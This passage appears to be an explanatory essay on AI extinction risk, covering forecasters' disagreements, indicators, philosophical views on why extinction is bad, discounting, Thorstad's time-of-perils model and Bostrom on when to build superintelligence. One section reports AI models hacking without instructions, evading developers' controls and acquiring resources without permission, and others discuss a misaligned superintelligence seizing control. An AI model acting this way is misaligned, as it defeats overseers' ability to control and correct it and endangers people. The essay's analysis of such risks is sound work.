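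Some evidence would push the groups further apart. The organisers asked whether at least three of five named alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would halve their own estimates by 2030. The concerned group's median would fall to 6% if they did and rise to 32% if they did not, while the median sceptic's estimate would stay the same in either case. Each group would learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds.

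Participants also disagreed about what the same event would imply. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, and the sceptics gave a 2% chance. Across both groups, ten people thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely and eight thought it would make it less likely. Two members of the concerned group would move their estimates in opposite directions. Vincent would go up to 60%, because AI that useful would probably be powerful enough to be dangerous. Stella would go down to 1%, because the question counted only production under human control, so such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI.

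These predicted reactions may be unreliable. The concerned group's median probability of existential catastrophe if two increasingly deadly AI disasters occurred by 2030 was 37% when members spent about ten minutes on the question. It was 17% when they spent about an hour on nearly the same question. Few members expected new policies to change their estimates much, yet three lowered their estimates during the project because of how governments were responding.

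### What has happened since

AI has already met one of the indicators. Participants forecast whether, by 2030, it would solve one of several famous mathematical problems, including the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of the problems, Navier–Stokes. This is strong evidence that AI has advanced faster than most participants expected, but by their own account it should hardly change their views on extinction. The sceptics' median forecast for existential catastrophe was 0.12% if AI solved one of the problems and 0.10% if it did not, while the concerned group's was 20% if it did and 24% if it did not. The indicator was therefore a poor test of the two groups' disagreement.

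The break-ins of summer 2026 bear on another indicator, which was whether developers would try to disable or destroy one of their own expensive AI systems after it sought power, for instance by hacking without instructions or evading its developers' controls. The concerned group gave this a 30% chance and the sceptics 5%. OpenAI's models have since done both. Whether the indicator has been met depends on what OpenAI did to the models afterwards, and on whether halting a test or a training run counts as disabling a system.

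The incidents are also partial evidence on the METR question, because agents obtained resources without permission. But acquiring resources during a test is easier than surviving outside one while people try to shut the system down. The indicator requires an evaluator to conclude that models can do this and also plan their own replication. A sceptic who had put the chance of this at 1% should raise that estimate even before any evaluator reaches that conclusion.

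The concerned group has so far found little reassurance in the researchers' opinions, since Christiano and Soares both still sound very worried. The indicator requires three of the five named researchers to halve their estimates by 2030, so if neither Christiano nor Soares does, all three of the others would have to.

Governments have begun to respond, as many sceptics expected. Two days after the 2026 panel survey closed, the United States suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute says this did not count as restricting a release, because the models were already public. Sceptics can cite the suspension as evidence that governments will act before a catastrophe, though people who are more worried can object that it came only after release.

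### What would settle the matter

Humanity's survival will often be weak evidence about which forecast of extinction was better. Suppose one forecaster puts the probability of extinction by 2036 at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%. The first is giving survival a probability of 90% and the second 99.9%. If humanity survives, someone who had considered the two equally credible should favour the second by only 53% to 47%. Survival would be much stronger evidence against a forecaster who had put extinction at 90%, favouring the 0.1% forecast over theirs by about ten to one. It would be little evidence against someone who had predicted only that superintelligence would be fatal, if nobody had built it by then.

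McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, looked for more informative events by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters. They turned the answers into 75 questions, and eight forecasters rated how informative they expected each to be about extinction from AI by 2100. Extinction here meant a population below 5,000. The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and people would fail to respond effectively. The second was whether AI systems would take away important freedoms from many people by 2030, for example by preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

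Even the best question gave the forecasters only about 6% of the information they would gain from knowing whether extinction would happen. Still, it combines two disagreements between the sceptics and the concerned group, over whether AI will do great harm and whether society will stop it in time. A disaster followed by effective controls would support the sceptics' confidence in human institutions, while a series of worsening disasters that nobody managed to stop would undermine it.

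Smaller disasters may provide evidence sooner. The 2026 panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. If such an event happened, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031. Together, these estimates imply roughly a 16% chance of such an event by 2031. One such event would be weak evidence about extinction, since many technologies have killed 50 people, but how governments and companies responded could show how well they learn from failure.

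If extinction depends on a single transition, the most informative evidence will come from systems close to superintelligence. Researchers would need to know whether those systems keep the aims their developers intended even when they could resist correction. Years of safe operation with such systems would be much stronger evidence than the same number of years with weaker ones. But on Yudkowsky and Soares's view, that evidence may come too late to use.

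## Whether the date changes how bad extinction would be

Suppose an AI kills everyone without warning in 2036. Or suppose AI harms nobody, but people choose to have fewer and fewer children until births stop around 2226 and the last person dies of old age around 2326. Humanity goes extinct in both cases, but most people would say the killing is far worse. The cases differ in how humanity ends as well as when, so we have to consider each harm separately to see how much depends on the date.

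### Three kinds of harm

Sudden extinction would kill about 8 billion people with roughly 40 years left to live on average, destroying some 320 billion years of life. In the slow decline nobody dies early, although the last generations might be lonely and short of carers. This difference comes mostly from how extinction happens rather than when. An AI that killed 8 billion people in 2326 would harm them as much as it would harm us by killing us in 2036. But the date matters a great deal for people alive today, because hardly any of them would live to see 2326.

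More people would also be born during the decline. About 130 million babies are born each year. If that number fell in a straight line to zero over 200 years, another 13 billion people would be born, compared with about 1.3 billion in the ten years before a sudden extinction in 2036. But both kinds of extinction would prevent all later lives, and there could be vastly more of those. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion more people would be born if humanity lasted another 10 million years at a steady population.

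Extinction would also destroy much of what living people value. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler imagines a world where everyone lives a normal lifespan but no more babies are born. He expects that many people would lose interest in cancer research, political reform and even some everyday pleasures, because the point of these things depends on humanity continuing. Sudden extinction would spare people that despair, but would cut off whatever they were doing. People in a slow decline could finish their work and say goodbye, knowing that nobody would come after them. They would probably mind less if they had chosen not to have children than if they had wanted children and could not have them.

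*Unfinished Business* develops the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's suggestion that extinction any time soon would be unfortunate because humanity would leave important business unfinished. That business might include a complete theory of the universe or an end to war. This is a reason to prefer a later date even if nobody dies early in either case. But if people finished the business by 2326, the argument would give them no reason to want humanity to last until 2400.

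### Parfit's two wars

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would say the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth could remain habitable for another billion years, so killing the last 1% might prevent nearly all of civilised history.

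If extinction is so bad because of the future it prevents, it hardly matters whether it happens in 2036 or 2326. The 12 billion extra lives in the slow decline are only about 0.002% of the 500 trillion future lives Sagan estimated. On this view, a peaceful end by choice is almost as bad as the killing of everyone alive. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick accepted this in the nineteenth century, calling a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". The date matters only over much longer periods. If humanity could have lasted 10 million years, extinction after 5 million would lose half as much as extinction now.

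Many people reject the assumption that it is a loss when someone who would have been happy never exists. They think we have reason to make people happy, but not to create more people because they would be happy. Owen Clifton's 2025 paper (abstract published by Queen's University) raises another difficulty for the view that extinction is bad because of the happiness lost. Losing a utopian future seems terrible and losing a dystopian one does not, yet a dystopia with enough people could contain more total happiness than a utopia. Clifton asks whether the value of rational activity better explains why extinction would be bad.

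### Lenman on sooner and later

Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that from an impersonal standpoint, which favours no particular person or generation, it does not matter whether humanity ends sooner or later. Humanity will have a last generation whatever we do, so postponing extinction changes only which generation that is. Anyone who thinks later is better has to explain why more generations are better than fewer, since a novel does not improve just because it has more chapters.

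Lenman thinks people have personal reasons to want successors. They would like somebody to remember them and take an interest in their work, much as many people want children. Other reasons can outweigh these, for example if the successors would live in misery.

On this view, the killing in 2036 is still horrifying because of what it does to its victims, but the extra 290 years in the slow decline have no impersonal value. They matter to us because they would give us several generations of successors, but people in 2220 would want successors as much as we do and would have none.

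The argument is persuasive against someone who values the length of human history for its own sake, but less so against someone who thinks each good life makes the world better and so has a straightforward reason to want more generations. It is also hard to accept when applied to the past. If humanity had died out peacefully in the year 1000, nearly all of the world's science and music would never have existed, and it seems strange to say that this would not have mattered apart from its effects on particular people.

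### Going extinct and being extinct

*Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes *going extinct*, the process by which humanity ends, from *being extinct*, the condition that follows, much as dying differs from being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct violently would be bad, but people disagree about whether being extinct would also be bad.

Torres thinks, with some qualifications, that the date does not change how bad extinction would be. On this view, extinction is bad if people suffer or die early, but there is nothing bad about it if everyone freely decides to have no children. Torres still strongly favours preventing catastrophes that could kill everyone, because the suffering would be immense. People who knew that they and everyone they loved were about to die, and that nobody would survive them, might feel a despair that ordinary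 disasters do not cause. Killing everyone in 2326 would be as dreadful as killing everyone in 2036.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion about right and wrong in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), which applies contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. She considers four reasons why causing extinction might be wrong: millions of people would never be born, rational life and civilisation would disappear, existing people would suffer or die, and they would endure psychological trauma. She accepts only the last two, because people who never exist have no standpoint from which to reject a principle. On this view, an AI company that caused the deaths in 2036 would wrong everyone alive, while couples who chose childlessness in 2200 would wrong nobody unless they left others to grow old without care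 or made them despair.

Johann Frick also denies that extinction is wrong because it prevents happy lives, but he thinks being extinct would be a loss. In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), he argues that humanity has *final value*, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and that the fitting response is to sustain it. The slow decline would therefore be regrettable even if everyone chose it. It would be less regrettable than sudden extinction, because humanity would last 290 years longer and nobody would be killed. Unlike Parfit's argument, Frick's gives us no reason to create as many people as possible, since a small, lasting population would also preserve humanity.

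Critics have objected to this position in two ways. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, challenge how Finneron-Burns and Frick treat merely possible people, and consider whether such people could have a claim to exist. Fanciullo, in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues against views that add the value of humanity's existence to the value of future people's welfare. One difficulty is that if humanity's existence is valuable whatever people's lives are like, we could have some reason to prolong a future in which everyone is miserable. *Human extinction and conditional value* (2026) therefore separates outright value views from conditional ones. Someone who holds a conditional view could say that humanity's existence adds value only if people's lives are worth living.

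A few philosophers think being extinct would be an improvement. David Benatar believes that coming into existence always harms people, but he accepts extinction only through people not having children, not through killing. He would therefore prefer the slow decline to the killing in 2036. He might still want the decline to be shorter, since 13 billion more people would be born during it, though he allows that creating some people might be justified if it spared the last generation a miserable end. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, considers another reason for pessimism, humanity's abysmal treatment of animals. This may be a bad sign for any minds that people create in computers and regard as tools.

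### Discounting

Economists often give a loss less weight the further away it is. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a loss 200 years from now counts for about 13% of the same loss today:

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

One death today would then outweigh seven deaths in 2226.

There are good reasons to discount some future benefits. A thousand pounds will do less for people in 2226 if they are much richer than we are, and a plan to help them is worth less if they may never exist. The economist Nicholas Stern allowed for the risk of extinction, which he put at 0.1% a year. At that rate, a benefit 200 years away keeps about 82% of its weight. According to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's rate is at least ten times too high. At a tenth of the rate, the benefit would keep 98%.

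Unlike either of those reasons, *pure time preference* treats a death as less bad merely because it happens later. Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen illustrated the problem by asking readers to imagine learning, at 21, that they would soon die of cancer because Cleopatra had once wanted an extra helping of dessert. Her pleasure does not outweigh a reader's life just because it came 2,000 years earlier.

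People plausibly owe more to their own children than to strangers in distant centuries, and a defender of discounting might appeal to this. But such duties do not shrink by a fixed percentage each year, and they do not make a stranger's death less bad for the stranger. If we reject pure time preference, later extinction is better only because of what the extra years contain, such as the lives of people born in them or the work people complete.

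### The last chance to prevent it

The date also affects what people should do, even if extinction would be equally bad whenever it happened. If births are falling in 2050, governments can spend decades trying different policies and keep the ones that work. Even if recovery came late and left a smaller population, people could still learn from their mistakes and try again, which would be impossible after a sudden extinction.

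The important date for a decision is therefore the last one on which people can still prevent extinction, and that date may come long before anyone dies. Suppose people lose control to a misaligned superintelligence in 2035, and it leaves them alone until it takes their farmland in 2250. The deaths come more than two centuries later, but the chance to prevent them ends in 2035. Irving and Greenblatt both allow for a gap of this kind. Anyone who wants to leave such a danger to later generations needs to show that those generations could still undo the early steps.

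### What reducing the risk this century is worth

Parfit's argument suggests that almost any reduction in the risk of extinction would be enormously valuable, because it would raise the chance of a very long future. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) shows that this does not follow if later centuries are as dangerous as this one.

His simplest model, which he takes from Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, gives every century that humanity survives the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then:

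V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, humanity will probably not last long, so the expected value of its whole future is only four times the value of a single century, compared with 999 times if the risk is 0.1%.

Now suppose people reduce this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, without affecting later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Survival is worth this century's value plus a future with the same prospects as before, or *v* + V, which equals *v* ÷ *r*. The gain is therefore:

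fr × (v ÷ r) = fv

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human existence, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. At 20%, halving it raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries. At 2%, the chance rises by only one point, but survival is worth 50 centuries. Eliminating this century's risk is worth only one century. That is a great deal, since a century includes billions of lives, but far less than the value of the whole future.

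A higher estimate of the risk of extinction does not raise the value of preventing it, and for equal reductions in percentage points, it lowers the value. Cutting the risk from 20% to 19% is worth a twentieth of a century, while cutting it from 2% to 1% is worth half a century.

The result changes if the danger is temporary. Let the risk stay at *r* for *N* centuries and then drop to a much lower level. If *S* is the value of the future once the danger has passed, reducing this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth:

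fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹S

The first part can never exceed *fv*. The second can be very large, because people who survive the dangerous period can expect a long future. Thorstad calculates what a 10% reduction in this century's risk would be worth, in centuries, if the risk starts at 20%:

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 5 centuries | Danger lasts 20 centuries |
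|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 3 |

If the risk never fell, the same reduction would be worth 0.1 centuries. It is worth a lot only if the danger ends soon and the risk afterwards is very low.

Thorstad doubts that both will hold. Some people hope that humanity will become wiser, but he sees little evidence that wisdom will grow fast enough to reduce the risk that much. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that most of the risk comes from new technology rather than consumption, and that countries tend to underspend on protection that benefits everyone. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but most of the danger comes from human activity.

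Thorstad sets aside the most relevant possibility here, that AI itself will end the dangerous period. A superintelligence that remained safe might protect people from engineered diseases, wars and rival AI systems. The concerned forecasters in the 2023 collaboration expected roughly this pattern, with most of the risk coming before 2100. Thorstad's simple result is therefore a stronger objection to the view that the danger will recur every century than to the view that there will be one transition.

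Someone who is unsure which pattern is right should give considerable weight to the temporary one. Suppose a person sees a 90% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century and a 10% chance that it drops to 0.01% after two centuries. For that person, a 10% reduction in this century's risk is worth:

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 160 ≈ 16 centuries

In an online discussion, Thorstad agrees that, on many assumptions, even a one-in-a-million chance that a strong version of this pattern holds can make prevention astronomically valuable. He regards his argument as one of several that each lower the estimated value of prevention by some orders of magnitude, and he doesn't expect it to defeat the case for prevention on its own.

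### When to build superintelligence

People already alive face death from ordinary causes as well as the risk of extinction. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths. Delaying superintelligence could make it safer, but some people would die during the delay.

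About 170,000 people die each day, which adds up to about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of humanity. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all of these deaths, delaying it by a year saves lives among people now alive only if the delay lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points. The necessary reduction is smaller if, without the delay, AI would probably have killed the people who die that year.

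Someone who cares mainly about humanity's whole future would be willing to wait longer, because the main drawback of delay is then the chance that something else ends humanity first. At Stern's rate of 0.1% a year, a delay is worthwhile if it reduces the AI risk by more than about 0.1 percentage points a year. At a tenth of that rate, the threshold is 0.01 percentage points. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile on this view if they made humanity safer. But *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent, rather than waiting longer, could easily be rational for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk.

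In Bostrom's models, which count only existing people, the best delay before launching superintelligence is typically less than ten years. It is longest when safety research makes slow but real progress. If research is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it achieves almost nothing, waiting is mostly pointless. Discounting future years of life at 3% also favours waiting, because it reduces the value of the centuries that superintelligence might add. But if superintelligence would also make life much better, discounting can favour launching earlier, because it makes a delay in that improvement matter more.

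Bostrom also accounts for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them. When he gives each additional year of life less value than the one before, the optimal wait in his models becomes somewhat longer.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom's conclusion depends heavily on leaving out future generations. In an introduction to the paper, Bostrom explains that he had planned to analyse their interests too but set the subject aside, and that other important factors would affect which date was best overall.

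Including future generations does not always favour delay. Da Silva (2015), in *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction*, argues that if we judge acts by their consequences, large enough gains for people now alive could make up for earlier extinction. Suppose superintelligence gave 8 billion people 1,400 years each, after which humanity ended. They would live as many years in total as a population of 8 billion would in 1,400 years of ordinary history. The exchange might be good if humanity would otherwise have died out within 1,400 years, but if it would have lasted 10 million years, almost all the years of life that people could have had would be lost.

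In many of his models, Bostrom prefers to develop the capability quickly and then pause before using it widely, because researchers could learn most from the actual system. He recommends basing the launch date on safety tests instead of fixing it in advance. The tests he imagines catch very dangerous systems but distinguish poorly between moderate risks. A system with a 10% chance of causing catastrophe passes nine times in ten, and one with a 20% chance passes eight times in ten. If a system were equally likely to be either one, a single pass would raise the probability that it is the safer one only from 50% to 53%. Such a pause also requires that people can still control the system during testing and are willing to keep waiting if it fails.
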